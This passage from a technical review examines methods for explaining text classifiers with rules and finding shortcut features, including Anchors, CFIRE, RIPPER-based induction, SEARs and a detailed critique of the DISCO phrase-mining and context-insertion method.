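An anchor often applies to few other texts. In *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024) ran Anchors on a classifier that only counts words in IMDB film reviews. When the classifier could use only the 10 most common words, the anchors for a sample of 50 reviews covered 32% of the data on average. With 10,000 words, they covered only 7%, but their average correctness rose from 0.54 to 0.65. Cesarini and colleagues suggest that the larger vocabulary allowed more precise rules with rarer words.

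One way to describe the whole classifier is to compute anchors for many inputs and keep a selection. *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 700 small neural networks trained on 14 datasets of numerical tables, so the results may not carry over to text. Each selection had to include a rule for every class and have better-than-chance precision overall. When selections were limited to as many anchors as the paper's own method needed rules, they failed this requirement for 564 of the networks. Without the limit, they failed for only 65, but were 2.2 times as large on average.

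CFIRE also starts from local explanations, but combines them before it writes any rules. For each class, it takes these steps:

1. It computes attribution scores for all inputs that the model assigned to the class, and marks a feature as important for an input if it has more than 1% of the total score.
2. It finds sets of features that are important together in at least 1% of these inputs.
3. For each set, it finds the narrowest range of values that contains the inputs in question. If the range also includes too many inputs that the model assigned to other classes, a decision tree splits it.
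4. It selects a small number of ranges that together cover as many of the class's inputs as possible.

The dataset closest to text is for spam detection and describes e-mails by 57 numerical features. On this dataset, about nine CFIRE rules matched the networks' predictions with an average F1 of 0.87. Anchors reached 0.45 with a similar number of rules, and 0.76 with about 22 rules when the number was not limited. CFIRE took about three minutes per network, while Anchors took two hours.

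However, when local methods disagree, the rules CFIRE builds from them can disagree too. Müller and colleagues show two sets of rules for the same network, which predicts whether a person will donate blood. With LIME's scores, the rule for "will donate" required a recent previous donation and a sufficient total amount of blood given. With integrated gradients, it required only a large total amount, and the time since the last donation appeared in the rule for the opposite prediction. The F1 scores, which measure fidelity, were 0.899 and 0.895, so they give no reason to prefer either account of what the network uses.

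### Learning rules from weighted words

Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018), in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, used gradients to build rules that explain a text classifier. The classifier, a neural network, sorted newsgroup posts into medicine, space, electronics and cryptography, with an F1 of 0.82. Its input was 30,346 word weights, each reflecting how often a word occurred in the post and how rare it was elsewhere.

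The method scored every word in each test post with gradient times input and kept only the sign of the score. A value of 1 means the word is present and pushes towards the predicted class, −1 means it is present but pushes away from that class, and 0 almost always means the word is absent. The signs for the 1,000 most informative words were passed to RIPPER, a rule-learning program, which learned separate rules for each class. RIPPER adds conditions to a rule until the rule fits one part of the data, then removes conditions that do not help on another part.

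The rules matched the network's predictions with an average F1 of 0.80. Their precision against the predicted label was 0.95, but their recall was only 0.69, so they missed about three in ten of the predictions for an average class. Posts about space were the easiest to describe, with an F1 of 0.90, because a single word often identified them. Posts about electronics and cryptography required longer combinations of words and reached an F1 of 0.75.

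Some of these combinations are hard to interpret. One rule for electronics requires a value of 1 for "used" and the absence of "people", "key", "don", "use", "edu", "medication", "concept" and "did". Sushil and colleagues explain that the missing words rule out other classes. The absence of "medication", for example, rules out medicine. But a person looking for a shortcut can't easily tell whether the absence of "did" reflects something the network learned or an accident of the search. The value for "used" also comes from the network's gradient, not just from whether the word appears, so one has to run the network on a new post before applying the rule to it.

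The search is also unstable. Sushil and colleagues ran RIPPER with 50 random seeds and many settings for the minimum number of posts a rule must cover. The standard deviation of the F1 scores was between 10% and 18%, depending on the class. They report the best result because they wanted the closest approximation of the network, so 0.80 is the best of many runs, and a single run may do much worse.

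### Looking for rewrites, errors and suspicious words

Other methods don't try to describe all of a classifier's behaviour. They look for a particular sign of trouble.

SEARs (semantically equivalent adversarial rules), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin also introduced in 2018, are replacement rules that flip some predictions while keeping the meaning of the text. The method paraphrases texts by translating them into other languages and back, then keeps the paraphrases that mean the same but receive a different label. It then looks for edits that have this effect on many texts, such as replacing "movie" with "film". People check that the small set of final rules preserves the meaning.

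A SEAR is an automatically discovered invariance test, so it is stronger evidence than an association. But the method can find only features that a paraphrase alters. Paraphrasing usually preserves a film's title and a review's topic, so a classifier could rely on either without any SEAR revealing it. A flipped prediction also shows that the wording matters, but not which label the original word generally favours.

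Hedderich, Fischer, Klakow and Vreeken took a different starting point in *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors*, published in 2022. Their program, Premise, receives texts marked as correctly or wrongly classified, and returns word patterns that are typical of one group. To avoid a long list of overlapping patterns, it looks for the set M that minimises

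L(M) + L(D | M)

Here L(M) is the length of a description of the patterns, and L(D | M) is the length of a description of the data once the patterns are known. A pattern is worth including only if it shortens the second description by more than it lengthens the first. This penalises patterns that fit a few texts by chance.

Premise can show developers where a model fails, and has been used on visual question answering and named entity recognition models. It is less suited to finding shortcuts, because they cause few errors unless the test data break the association between the feature and the label, as HANS does. Unlike Anchors, Premise also needs true labels.

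In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020), Wang and Culotta tried to automate the judgement of whether a correlation is spurious. Their example is "Spielberg", which is correlated with positive film reviews but does not express approval. The method starts with words that strongly influence a classifier. For each word, it compares texts that contain the word with similar texts that don't, and estimates how much the word itself affects the label. A second classifier, trained on words that people have already sorted, uses these estimates to sort other words into spurious and genuine. Because it uses general statistics rather than the words themselves, it can be trained on one kind of text and also work on another.

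In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, also from 2022, Tianlu Wang and colleagues relied less on human labels. They used attribution methods to find words that strongly influence predictions, then compared that influence across datasets for the same task. A word that matters in one collection of reviews but not in another is suspect. They also checked such words by replacing them with similar ones, because a word that is genuinely relevant to the task should have near-synonyms that the model treats similarly.

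Both methods do more than list influential words, but they give each word a single label, spurious or genuine. That works for "Spielberg" but badly for a word like "not", which is relevant to the task and spurious only when a rule uses it alone. Comparing datasets also misses any spurious word that has the same association in all of them.

### Mining phrases without a causal test

In fact-checking, a rule can look like a shortcut without being one. *Finding Shortcuts to a black-box model using Frequent Sequence Mining* (Smit, 2023), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, studied a neural fact-checker called ExPred. The data came from FEVER, a collection of claims with evidence from Wikipedia. In the version Smit used, the evidence supports 73% of the claims and refutes 27%.

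Smit divided the training claims by their true label and searched each group for frequent sequences of up to four words. He discarded sequences that were frequent in both groups. He turned the rest into rules, such as "'is not a' → refuted", and measured how often ExPred's predictions matched them. The ten strongest rules had a precision of 100% against the true label and between 85% and 100% against ExPred's predictions. Nine predict "refuted", with phrases such as "has yet to" and "was unable to". The tenth is "'There is a' → supported".

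When a phrase and a label always go together in the data, a rule's high precision against the predicted label may just mean that the model is accurate. It doesn't show that ExPred relies heavily on these phrases, although Smit takes it as a sign of this. For example, if the evidence refutes every claim that contains "has yet to", a fact-checker that carefully compares each claim with its evidence will also predict "refuted" every time. The rule would then have 100% precision, even if the model gave the phrase no special weight.

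Smit altered some claims and reports success rates between 60% and 90% for ten replacements. But changing "is not a" to "is also a" reverses the claim's meaning, so a sound fact-checker should change its answer too. Other replacements, such as changing "was incapable of" to "was nominated for", produce a different claim altogether. The thesis describes success both as a wrong prediction after the replacement and as a reversed prediction. These descriptions conflict when the replacement reverses the true label, because a model that was right before and reverses its prediction is still right. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether ExPred uses these phrases as shortcuts. A better test would put a phrase into contexts where it should not decide the label, a step that DISCO adds to phrase mining.

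### When the rules are the classifier

If the rules themselves make the predictions, there is no doubt about whether the model really follows them. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a classifier as the first stage of EXTC, a system described in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*. Each rule is a short paragraph in ordinary English, with a label, a description of the texts it applies to, a list of exceptions and some examples. A language model, gpt-4.1-mini, decides whether each rule applies to a text. If none does, the text gets a default label.

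The system learns its rules from errors, starting with none. If a rule applies to a text with a different true label, a language model rewrites the rule with a new exception. If no rule applies and the default is wrong, it writes a new rule. After each batch, the system searches all the rules written so far for the set S of at most eight that maximises

F1(S) − λ · |S| / n

on n validation texts, where λ sets the penalty for each extra rule. This search is cheap because the language model needs to judge each rule only once per text. The program can then combine the stored answers for any set of rules.

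The resulting rulebooks are short: five rules for a task about legal contracts, two for predicting from a paper's reviews whether a conference accepted it, and four for predicting whether a patient will return to hospital. Using a rulebook raised macro-F1 (F1 averaged over classes) from 0.743 to 0.790 on contracts and from 0.517 to 0.597 on hospital patients, compared with asking the same language model to reason without one. On paper reviews, the change from 0.789 to 0.795 was too small to distinguish from chance.

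Even when rules describe a whole classifier, reading them is not enough to know what it will do. One rule for paper reviews depends on whether gpt-4.1-mini classifies the reviewers' criticisms as "fixable". The rule is titled "Positive-leaning Mixed Reviews Override Critique", but it predicts rejection. Zhou, Chen and colleagues point out that the title describes the rule's exceptions.

In the later stages of EXTC, the rules again describe a separate classifier. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, is trained on explanations that the language model wrote when given the rulebook, then improves through further training. It is not given the rulebook when it classifies a text. The finished model was more accurate than the rulebook classifier on all three tasks, with macro-F1 scores of 0.851, 0.825 and 0.652, but agreed with it on only 84.6% of contract examples, 89.5% of papers and 87.1% of patients. These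 percentages are the rulebook's fidelity to the finished model.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues conclude that the small model has internalised the rules. The agreement is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because accurate classifiers often agree even when they rely on different features. On a task with two labels, two classifiers that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of texts even if their errors were independent, and errors on difficult texts usually coincide more than that. Measuring how much of the agreement comes from the rules would require the same figure for a small model trained without the rulebook. The remaining 10% to 15% also matters in a search for shortcuts, since a shortcut that the small model learned on its own would show up there.

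### Rules compared with feature scores

Cesarini and colleagues, in the journal *Cognitive Computation*, compared rules directly with explanations that score individual words. They conclude that the word-based explanations have higher fidelity. In their experiments, a global explanation is a simple model trained to imitate the classifier's predictions on the IMDB reviews:

| Imitating model | Form of explanation | Fidelity |
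|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | word weights | 0.99–1.00 |
| Naive Bayes | word weights | 0.86–0.90 |
| Decision tree | 20 rules | 0.76–0.88 |
| BRCG | one or two short rules | 0.55–0.63 |
| Random rules | rules | 0.50–0.53 |

The ranges cover vocabularies of 10 to 10,000 words, although BRCG, a method that searches for short logical rules, was too slow for the largest.

The comparison favours word weights because the classifier was a linear support vector machine, which adds up a weight for each word in the review and compares the total with a threshold. Logistic regression works the same way, so it should imitate the classifier almost perfectly, while twenty rules can only roughly approximate a sum over thousands of words. For this kind of classifier, word weights are the better explanation, and a shortcut such as "Spielberg" would be visible among them. The experiment can't show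 what happens with BERT, where a word's effect depends on the words around it. It also provides no fidelity figures for LIME or Anchors, since neither imitates the whole classifier.

Cesarini and colleagues then recruited 42 people online to classify reviews with and without explanations. They tested LIME, logistic regression, the decision tree and Anchors, and measured usefulness by how quickly people answered. Rules sped people up more than word scores did, and Anchors sped them up most. On a scale from 1 to 5, however, people were more satisfied with the global explanations (3.04 for logistic regression and 2.96 for the decision tree) than with Anchors (2.62) or LIME (2.55). Of the 39 who chose the explanation they trusted most, 27 picked logistic regression, 9 the decision tree, 2 LIME and 1 Anchors. The researchers concluded that global explanations are more satisfying and trustworthy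 but less practical than local ones.

"Practical" here means that a hint helps someone label a film review quickly. The study did not test the separate task of checking a classifier for shortcuts, and the trust ratings may be misleading for that purpose. Participants preferred explanations whose words made sense for the task, and one praised words that were "really related to the movie". A faithful explanation of a classifier that relies on "Posting" or "Spielberg" has to contain words that make no sense for the task, so people could wrongly distrust the explanation instead of the classifier.

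Rules are poor at reproducing every prediction of a classifier that adds up many small effects, and a high fidelity score would not show that they had found the features the classifier uses. But a search for shortcuts does not need a complete description of the classifier. A single rule based on a phrase can be worth investigating even if it covers 1% of the texts, provided that its support is large enough to rule out coincidence and that someone tests whether the phrase itself changes the prediction.

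## DISCO: finding phrase rules and testing them in new contexts

DISCO searches a classifier's training data for phrases that tend to occur with one predicted label. It then moves each phrase into other texts and checks whether the classifier still predicts that label. Smit's phrase mining had no such check, so his rules could match the predictions of a fact-checker that gave the phrases no special weight. The method works on a finished classifier and needs only its training texts and its output probabilities. It has four steps:

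1. Find all phrases that occur in at least a minimum number of training texts.
2. Score how strongly each phrase goes with each predicted label, and drop the weak pairs.
3. Insert each remaining phrase into texts about which the classifier is undecided.
4. Keep the phrase and the label as a rule if the classifier's mean probability for that label is above 0.7.

Zhang and colleagues call every rule that remains after these steps a shortcut. One of their examples is "'the best movie' → positive", which most people would accept as a good reason for the prediction. They therefore use the word more broadly than Geirhos and colleagues, who define a shortcut as a rule that stops working on data from a different source.

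### Mining frequent phrases

A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹⁶ four-word phrases, too many to try, so DISCO considers only phrases that occur often in the training data. This choice also fits earlier research, cited by Zhang and colleagues, in which frequent patterns were more likely to become shortcuts.

Finding such phrases is a case of frequent sequence mining. Given a collection of sequences and a support threshold σ, the task is to find every subsequence that occurs in at least σ of the sequences. The sequences can be texts or, for example, shopping histories, where a frequent subsequence might be a camera, then a tripod, then a flash.

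DISCO uses an algorithm called DESQ-COUNT. In *DESQ*, Beedkar and Gemulla (2016) tested DESQ-COUNT on data that included about 21.6 million text sequences. The user describes the wanted phrases with a pattern expression, in which a dot matches any word and parentheses mark the words to keep. The expression (.){4,10} produces every run of four to ten consecutive words. The expression (.)[.{0,3}(.)]+ allows up to three skipped words between consecutive kept words.

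DESQ-COUNT first counts how many texts contain each word. It then generates the phrases in each text that fit the expression, but abandons a phrase as soon as it would include a word below the threshold. This loses no frequent phrases, because a phrase cannot occur in more texts than its rarest word. If the threshold is 20 and only 12 reviews contain "subtitled", the program can ignore every phrase with that word. Finally, it counts how many texts contain each remaining phrase, including each text only once even if it repeats the phrase.

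Zhang and colleagues used four datasets, with these settings:

| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Phrase length | Minimum support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | whether a film review is positive or negative | 4–10 | 20 |
| SST-2 | whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 2–10 | 100 |
| MultiRC | whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true or false | 3–10 in the query, 4–10 in the passage | 200 |
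| CLIMATE-FEVER | whether a passage is relevant to a claim about the climate | 2–10 in the claim, 2–10 in the passage | 200 |

Phrase lengths are in tokens, and punctuation marks appear to count, so "don't even" would have four. Zhang and colleagues report the rule "'this film' → negative" for BERT on Movies, although the phrase is shorter than the stated minimum.

In MultiRC and CLIMATE-FEVER, each input has two parts, a query and a document. A rule for these datasets is a pair of phrases with a label, (s_q, s_d) → y, and it applies only if s_q occurs in the query and s_d in the document. One rule for BERT on CLIMATE-FEVER predicts "relevant" when the query contains "in the" and the document contains "climate change". The two phrases are mined together, so the minimum support of 200 applies to the pair. The two sentiment datasets have no queries, so Zhang and colleagues gave every review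 the same one, "what is the sentiment of this review?"

Paired rules can be less informative than they look. A MultiRC rule for BERT combines "of the world trade center" in the passage with a question mark and two vertical bars in the query, and predicts "false". The bars only separate the question from the proposed answer, so most queries probably contain this pattern, and the rule in effect depends only on the passage. Support is also hard to interpret in MultiRC. Another rule, for a relative of BERT called SBERT, contains the phrase ", but the algarve". A phrase this specific is very unlikely to occur in 200 independently written passages. The dataset probably repeats each passage with many questions and proposed answers, so 200 inputs may represent only a handful of passages.

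### Scoring phrases against the model's predictions

DISCO next runs the classifier on all training texts and records the predicted labels. It compares how often the classifier predicts a label y for texts with the phrase s and for texts in general. The basic measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(s; y) = log( P(y | s) / P(y) )

P(y | s) is the share of texts containing s that the classifier labels y, and P(y) is the share of all texts it labels y. PMI is zero if the label is equally common with and without the phrase, and positive if it is more common with the phrase. These probabilities come from counting predicted labels over the whole training set, and differ from the probability the classifier outputs for a single text.

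PMI has no fixed upper limit and treats rare phrases generously. A phrase that occurs in one text gets the highest possible value for that text's label. DISCO therefore uses the normalised version (NPMI):

NPMI(s; y) = PMI(s; y) / (−log P(s, y))

P(s, y) is the share of all texts that both contain the phrase and receive the label. The PMI's divisor grows as this share shrinks, so rare phrases score lower. NPMI ranges from −1 (the phrase and label never occur together) through 0 (they are independent) to 1 (each occurs only with the other).

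Take an invented set of 1,000 film reviews, of which a classifier labels 500 negative. The phrase "in the first place" occurs in 40 reviews, perhaps because critics like to wonder why anyone made the film in the first place. The classifier labels 36 of the 40 negative, so P(y | s) is 0.9, P(y) is 0.5 and P(s, y) is 0.036. With natural logarithms, the score is

NPMI = log(0.9 / 0.5) / (−log 0.036) = 0.588 / 3.324 ≈ 0.18

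A score of 0.18 on a scale that ends at 1 looks weak for a phrase with 90% precision against the predicted label. But even if the classifier had labelled all 40 reviews negative, the score would have been only about 0.22. Other phrases in the same reviews would score as follows:

| Reviews with the phrase | Of these, predicted negative | Precision | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 100% | 0.18 |
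| 40 | 36 | 90% | 0.18 |
| 40 | 40 | 100% | 0.22 |
| 400 | 300 | 75% | 0.34 |
| 500 | 500 | 100% | 1.00 |

A phrase with 75% precision can score higher than one with 100% if it occurs often enough. A phrase scores 1 only if it occurs in every review the classifier labels negative and in no others.

The cut-off therefore matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues retain pairs with a "substantial level of correlation" but give no number. When the classifier predicts both labels equally often, a phrase with perfect precision reaches a score of 0.2 only if it occurs in at least one text in 32. A cut-off of 0.2 would act as a second, much stricter frequency threshold. In the invented example, it would discard "in the first place", even though that phrase has twice the minimum support for Movies.

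Using predicted labels is the right choice for a method meant to describe the classifier, but it may make little difference on training data, where most predictions match the true labels. As with Smit's rules, a high score may then reflect only an association in the data. The next step has to test whether the classifier relies on the phrase.

### Placing phrases in neutral contexts

Zhang and colleagues split each text x into a phrase s and its context c, the rest of the text, and write x = ⟨s, c⟩. To test a phrase, DISCO combines it with contexts from other training texts. For their toy classifier, whose training data included only positive book reviews, DISCO combines "this book" with contexts such as "is on the table". If the classifier still mostly predicts "positive", DISCO keeps the rule "'this book' → positive".

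The contexts must not decide the label by themselves. A context with "wonderful" in it might produce a positive prediction whatever phrase DISCO inserted. DISCO therefore uses only contexts that are neutral, meaning that the classifier gives the two labels y₀ and y₁ nearly equal probabilities:

|P_M(y₀ | c) − P_M(y₁ | c)| = |2 · P_M(y₀ | c) − 1| < ε

Here P_M is the probability that the classifier outputs, and ε is a tolerance between 0 and 1. The two expressions are equal because the probabilities of the two labels add up to 1. With a tolerance of 0.1, a context is neutral if the classifier gives each label a probability between 0.45 and 0.55.

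DISCO then inserts the phrase into m neutral contexts and averages the results:

mean(s, y) = (1/m) · Σⱼ P_M(y | ⟨s, cⱼ⟩)

It keeps the rule s → y if this mean exceeds 0.7, the threshold Zhang and colleagues used for all four datasets.

To continue the invented case, suppose that "in the first place" has passed the NPMI cut-off. So has "the second half of", which also occurs in 40 reviews, 36 of which the classifier labels negative. The table shows the classifier's probability for "negative" in five neutral contexts, first without either phrase and then with each phrase in the gap:

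| Context | Alone | With "in the first place" | With "the second half of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| he plays a teacher … who moves to Ohio | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| the film opened … at two festivals | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| it runs for two hours … with subtitles | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| the sequel … comes out in May | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| we saw it … on a Tuesday | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.53 |

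DISCO keeps "'in the first place' → negative" because the mean of 0.79 is above the threshold, even though one of the five values is not. It rejects "'the second half of' → negative". The two phrases had identical NPMI scores, so counting predictions could not have separated them. A likely explanation for the rejected phrase is that reviewers mention the second half of a film mostly to complain about it, and the classifier reacts to the complaint.

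The result depends on the tolerance and the number of contexts, but Zhang and colleagues report neither. If the tolerance were above 0.4, a context could count as neutral although the classifier already gave one label a probability above 0.7. Such a context would meet the threshold even if the phrase had no effect.

### The causal model behind the test

Zhang and colleagues justify the test with a structural causal model, a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to effects. It describes how an ideal classifier would work. A hidden variable z, the meaning of the text, influences both the phrase s and the rest of the text c. Together, s and c make up the input x. For example, a writer who dislikes a film may write both "the second half of" and "drags". "The second half of" then occurs with negative predictions even if only "drags" affects the classifier. Here z is a confounder, a common cause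 that makes two things occur together although neither influences the other.

The do-operator, from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, describes what happens when someone sets a variable to a chosen value by force and leaves everything else alone. Observing a phrase in a review provides information about the rest of the review, because the same person wrote both. Inserting a phrase into a review at random provides no such information. The difference shows in the weights given to the contexts:

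- observing the phrase: P(ŷ | s) = Σ P(ŷ | s, c) · P(c | s)
- inserting the phrase: P(ŷ | do(s)) = Σ P(ŷ | s, c) · P(c)

Both sums run over all contexts c, and ŷ is the predicted label. The first weights each context by how often it accompanies the phrase, and the second by how common it is in general. The classifier's response to a given combination, P(ŷ | s, c), is the same in both. (Zhang and colleagues spell out the role of z in both formulas, and their version of the first one omits a division by P(s).)

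Suppose half of all contexts are complaints and half are praise, but 90% of the contexts around "the second half of" are complaints. A classifier that ignores the phrase and labels complaints negative and praise positive will predict "negative" for 90% of the reviews that contain the phrase. If someone inserts the phrase into random contexts, that share falls to 50%. For a classifier that predicts "negative" whenever the phrase appears, the share is 100% in both cases. A large drop therefore suggests that the context caused the association.

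DISCO compares the mean probability after insertion with a fixed threshold instead of measuring this drop. A phrase whose association with a label falls from 95% to 72% therefore passes, although the context accounted for part of the original association. DISCO also averages only over neutral contexts, which are a small and unusual part of the data, while the second formula requires an average over all contexts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the choice of contexts may make the do-operator less effective.

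### What a passed test establishes

A phrase that passes the test can determine the label when the classifier is otherwise uncertain about a text. This is stronger evidence that the classifier relies on the phrase than any association would be. But the test doesn't show that the phrase would outweigh clear evidence for the other label.

Raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.7 means multiplying the odds by 7/3. If the phrase multiplies the odds of "negative" by the same factor in every text, adding it to a review that the classifier gives a 5% probability of being negative would raise that probability to only 11%, and the prediction would stay positive. For the toy classifier to call "this book is badly written" positive, "this book" has to outweigh "badly written", but the neutral contexts contain no such opposing evidence. Zhang and colleagues define a rule as a case in which the classifier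 relies primarily on the phrase instead of understanding the whole input, but their test supports only a weaker claim. A direct test of primary reliance would insert the phrase into texts that the classifier confidently and correctly gives the other label, and count how many predictions change.

The test also doesn't show whether the phrase affected the prediction in the texts where DISCO found it. Those reviews may contain other words that would have led to the same prediction without it. Checking this requires removing the phrase and seeing whether the prediction changes, which is how Ravuru and Srivastava test features in UNMASK.

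A phrase can also pass the test without being spurious, because it can carry part of the text's meaning. "The best movie" expresses approval, so inserting it into a neutral review makes the review more positive to a reader, and a classifier that understood every word should respond in the same way. Zhang and colleagues overlook such phrases in their causal argument. They reason that a classifier either captures the meaning of the text, in which case the association between phrase and label weakens after insertion, or depends on a mere statistical link between the two.

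Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their rules include both "spurious" and "genuine" reasons, with no distinction between them. They consider this a minor limitation because they set out to find every phrase that drives predictions and regard the distinction as subjective. They leave it to people to sort the rules afterwards.

The context test resembles an estimate of what Joshi and colleagues call the probability of sufficiency, the chance that adding a feature produces a label, except that it uses the predicted label instead of the true one. A phrase is suspect when adding it changes the prediction but would not change a reader's judgment. DISCO measures only the change in prediction, so a person would still have to judge whether, for example, adding "in the first place" to a neutral review really makes it negative.

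It can also be unclear which part of a phrase is responsible for the prediction, a problem that Zhang and colleagues do not discuss. Phrases for Movies must have at least four tokens, so "awful" can only appear in a rule as part of a longer phrase. A phrase such as "an awful film that" might pass the test only because it contains "awful". Similarly, "this book" would pass for both classifiers from the discussion of LIME, although one needed both words and the other needed only one of them. The anchor method could tell these classifiers apart by trying the words one at a time, but DISCO's shortest phrases have two tokens, so it would never test "book" alone. Running the same test on every part of each phrase that passes would fix this with little extra computation.

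Finally, an average can hide large differences between contexts. If the classifier gives the rule's label a probability of 0.99 in three contexts and 0.30 in two, the mean is 0.71 and DISCO keeps the rule, although the classifier predicts the opposite label in the latter two. Reporting the share of contexts in which the classifier predicts the rule's label would reveal this.

### Spliced texts

DISCO inserts phrases without adapting the grammar around them. To test "of the world trade center" in a MultiRC passage about farming, it produced "the floodwater recedes of the world trade center floodplains are usually good places". The inserted phrase is irrelevant to the question of what floodplains are good for, so a prediction of "false" for the correct answer "crops" is a convincing sign of a fault in BERT. But no person would write such a passage, and BERT may behave differently on natural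 text.

Zhang and colleagues present reusing contexts as a simple way to get understandable texts. They considered more complex methods of sampling new contexts, such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, which would build up a text through many small random changes, but rejected them because they need careful handling to keep the text fluent and neutral. They do not discuss how broken grammar might affect their results, and there are at least two reasons for concern.

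One problem is that damaging the sentence may itself affect the prediction. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah found that their sentiment model rated sentences as more negative when masking a word had made them ungrammatical. If clumsy insertions have the same effect on BERT, "negative" rules will pass the test more easily than "positive" ones, whatever the phrase. A simple control would be to insert random phrases of the same length into the same contexts. If these raised the mean probability of "negative" to 0.62, for example, a result of 0.72 for the tested phrase would be very weak evidence for its rule.

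A splice can also change the meaning. To test the rule "''t seem to' → negative" on SBERT, DISCO turned a sentence from a film review into "the cinematography and general beauty of this part 't seem to breathtaking". A reader would probably read this as "doesn't seem to be breathtaking", which is negative. The classifier's prediction may therefore be reasonable for the garbled sentence, so the example is poor evidence that the classifier ignores context.

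The published examples also show that a context can be neutral for the classifier but not for a reader. To test "n't" on an LSTM trained on SST-2, DISCO used a sentence about a film that "works the way a good noir should". The sentence is plainly favourable, but the LSTM must have scored it as nearly neutral for DISCO to use it. Neutral contexts may therefore include many texts that are difficult for the classifier or that it scores wrongly. A phrase could have more influence in such texts than in the ordinary texts that make up most of the data.

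### Contexts, labels and phrases outside the test

DISCO takes neutral contexts only from the training data, which limits how many it can find. Zhang and colleagues name this as a weakness and add that the neutral contexts DISCO selects may differ from the training contexts as a whole. The shortage probably gets worse as classifiers improve, because the training loss rewards confident predictions on these texts. A classifier that fits its training data well will be undecided about few of them, even after DISCO removes a phrase. Texts from another source could provide more contexts and would also show whether a rule holds outside the original dataset.

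The published method handles only tasks with two labels. This excludes the usual three-label form of language inference, the task behind much of the evidence on shortcuts. Extending the method to three labels seems possible but would need new settings. The 0.7 threshold would be much harder to meet, because a neutral context would give each label a probability of about one third. A phrase would have to multiply the odds of its label by about 4.7 to reach 0.7, compared with 2.3 in a two-label task.

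Zhang and colleagues also tested only consecutive phrases, although their definitions allow gaps. They leave gaps and more complex patterns to future research. DISCO may therefore miss a classifier's reliance on "not" followed a few words later by "funny", because the words in between vary and no single phrase occurs often enough to be found.

Mining phrases with gaps is difficult because there are so many candidates. A review of 100 words contains 97 runs of four consecutive words, but more than 3.9 million ways to choose four words in order with gaps of any size. DESQ-COUNT generates and counts the candidates text by text, which Beedkar and Gemulla found inefficient when each text produces many. They designed DESQ-DFS for such cases. It extends a sequence word by word, stops as soon as too few texts could contain it, and was more than ten times faster than DESQ-COUNT when each text had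 many candidates. Limiting the size of the gaps would reduce the number of candidates further, so mining phrases with short gaps looks feasible. Inserting them is harder, since DISCO would have to decide which words of the new context go into the gaps.

Even with gaps, a rule would consist of particular words in a particular order. A search for phrases therefore cannot find the overlap shortcut in language inference, which has no fixed words, or the length of a text, which is not a phrase. Testing in more contexts would not change this.

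## What DISCO's experiments show

Zhang and colleagues presented DISCO at a workshop in October 2024. They tested it on four datasets with three kinds of classifier: BERT, an LSTM, and SBERT, a version of BERT adapted to represent whole sentences. All three were older designs. Two of the datasets, Movies and MultiRC, come from ERASER, a benchmark for models that select evidence for their predictions. For a third, CLIMATE-FEVER, the researchers paired each claim with relevant and irrelevant passages.

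The phrase counts and the comparison with local explanations come from BERT only. The published example rules come from all three models.

### How many phrases survive

The table gives the number of phrases left after each step. For MultiRC and CLIMATE-FEVER, this is the number of phrase pairs, and the length of a pair is the combined length of its two phrases.

| Dataset | Frequent phrases | After the NPMI filter | After the context test | Average length of a rule | Shortest length allowed |
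|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 350 | 228 | 154 | 4.16 | 4 |
| SST-2 | 125 | 67 | 17 | 2.24 | 2 |
| MultiRC | 547 | 130 | 127 | 7.25 | 7 |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | 272 | 79 | 77 | 4.38 | 4 |

The context test removed 50 of the 67 candidates on SST-2 and 74 of the 228 on Movies. It removed only 3 of the 130 on MultiRC and 2 of the 79 on CLIMATE-FEVER.

One explanation is that BERT relies on nearly all of these pairs. The NPMI filter had already discarded more than 70% of the phrases on both datasets, so perhaps only the strongest were left. But the test may be too easy to pass. The published MultiRC rules, one for each model, all predict "false". If inserting any unrelated phrase into a passage makes a classifier more likely to predict "false", almost every candidate for that label will pass. A control with random phrases would show which explanation is right, but Zhang and colleagues report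 none.

The rules are also barely longer than the minimum of two tokens. The 17 rules for SST-2 average 2.24 tokens, so at least 13 of them must have exactly two. This is expected, because a short phrase occurs at least as often as any longer phrase that contains it. The length of a rule therefore mostly reflects the chosen minimum and is weak evidence of how much text BERT takes into account.

### Rules that look spurious

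For BERT on Movies, DISCO found the rule "'because he's' → negative". The phrase expresses no opinion, and Zhang and colleagues use it as their main example of a bad reason for a prediction. One of the texts they made to test the rule begins "while because he's laughing at the movie, terrance and phillip cuss repeatedly". BERT classified such texts as negative. The paper prints one altered text per rule and no probabilities, so readers can't tell how much the phrase affected any of the predictions.

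Another rule, "'in its' → positive", comes from BERT on SST-2, and there is no obvious reason why these words should matter. The rule "'don't even' → negative", from Movies, is more debatable. Zhang and colleagues list it among the incorrect shortcuts, but "don't even bother" is a natural way to warn people off a film.

The phrase "this film" predicts "negative" in a rule for BERT on Movies and "positive" in a rule for SBERT on SST-2. A phrase that expressed an opinion should predict the same label in both collections of reviews, so the reversal is a good sign that at least one of the rules is spurious. The reversal could come from a difference between the datasets or between the models, and the published examples don't show which.

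### Agreement with local explanations

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the rules describe BERT faithfully by comparing them with explanations of single predictions. They took texts that contain a rule's phrase and that BERT assigns the rule's label, then used a local explanation method to rank the words of each text by attribution score. If the phrase drives the prediction, as the rule implies, its words should rank near the top.

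They measured this with nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), a measure developed to grade search results. It adds up the value of the relevant items among the top k, counting items less the further down they appear, and divides the total by the best total possible. Here the relevant items are the words of the phrase, and each word's value is its attribution score.

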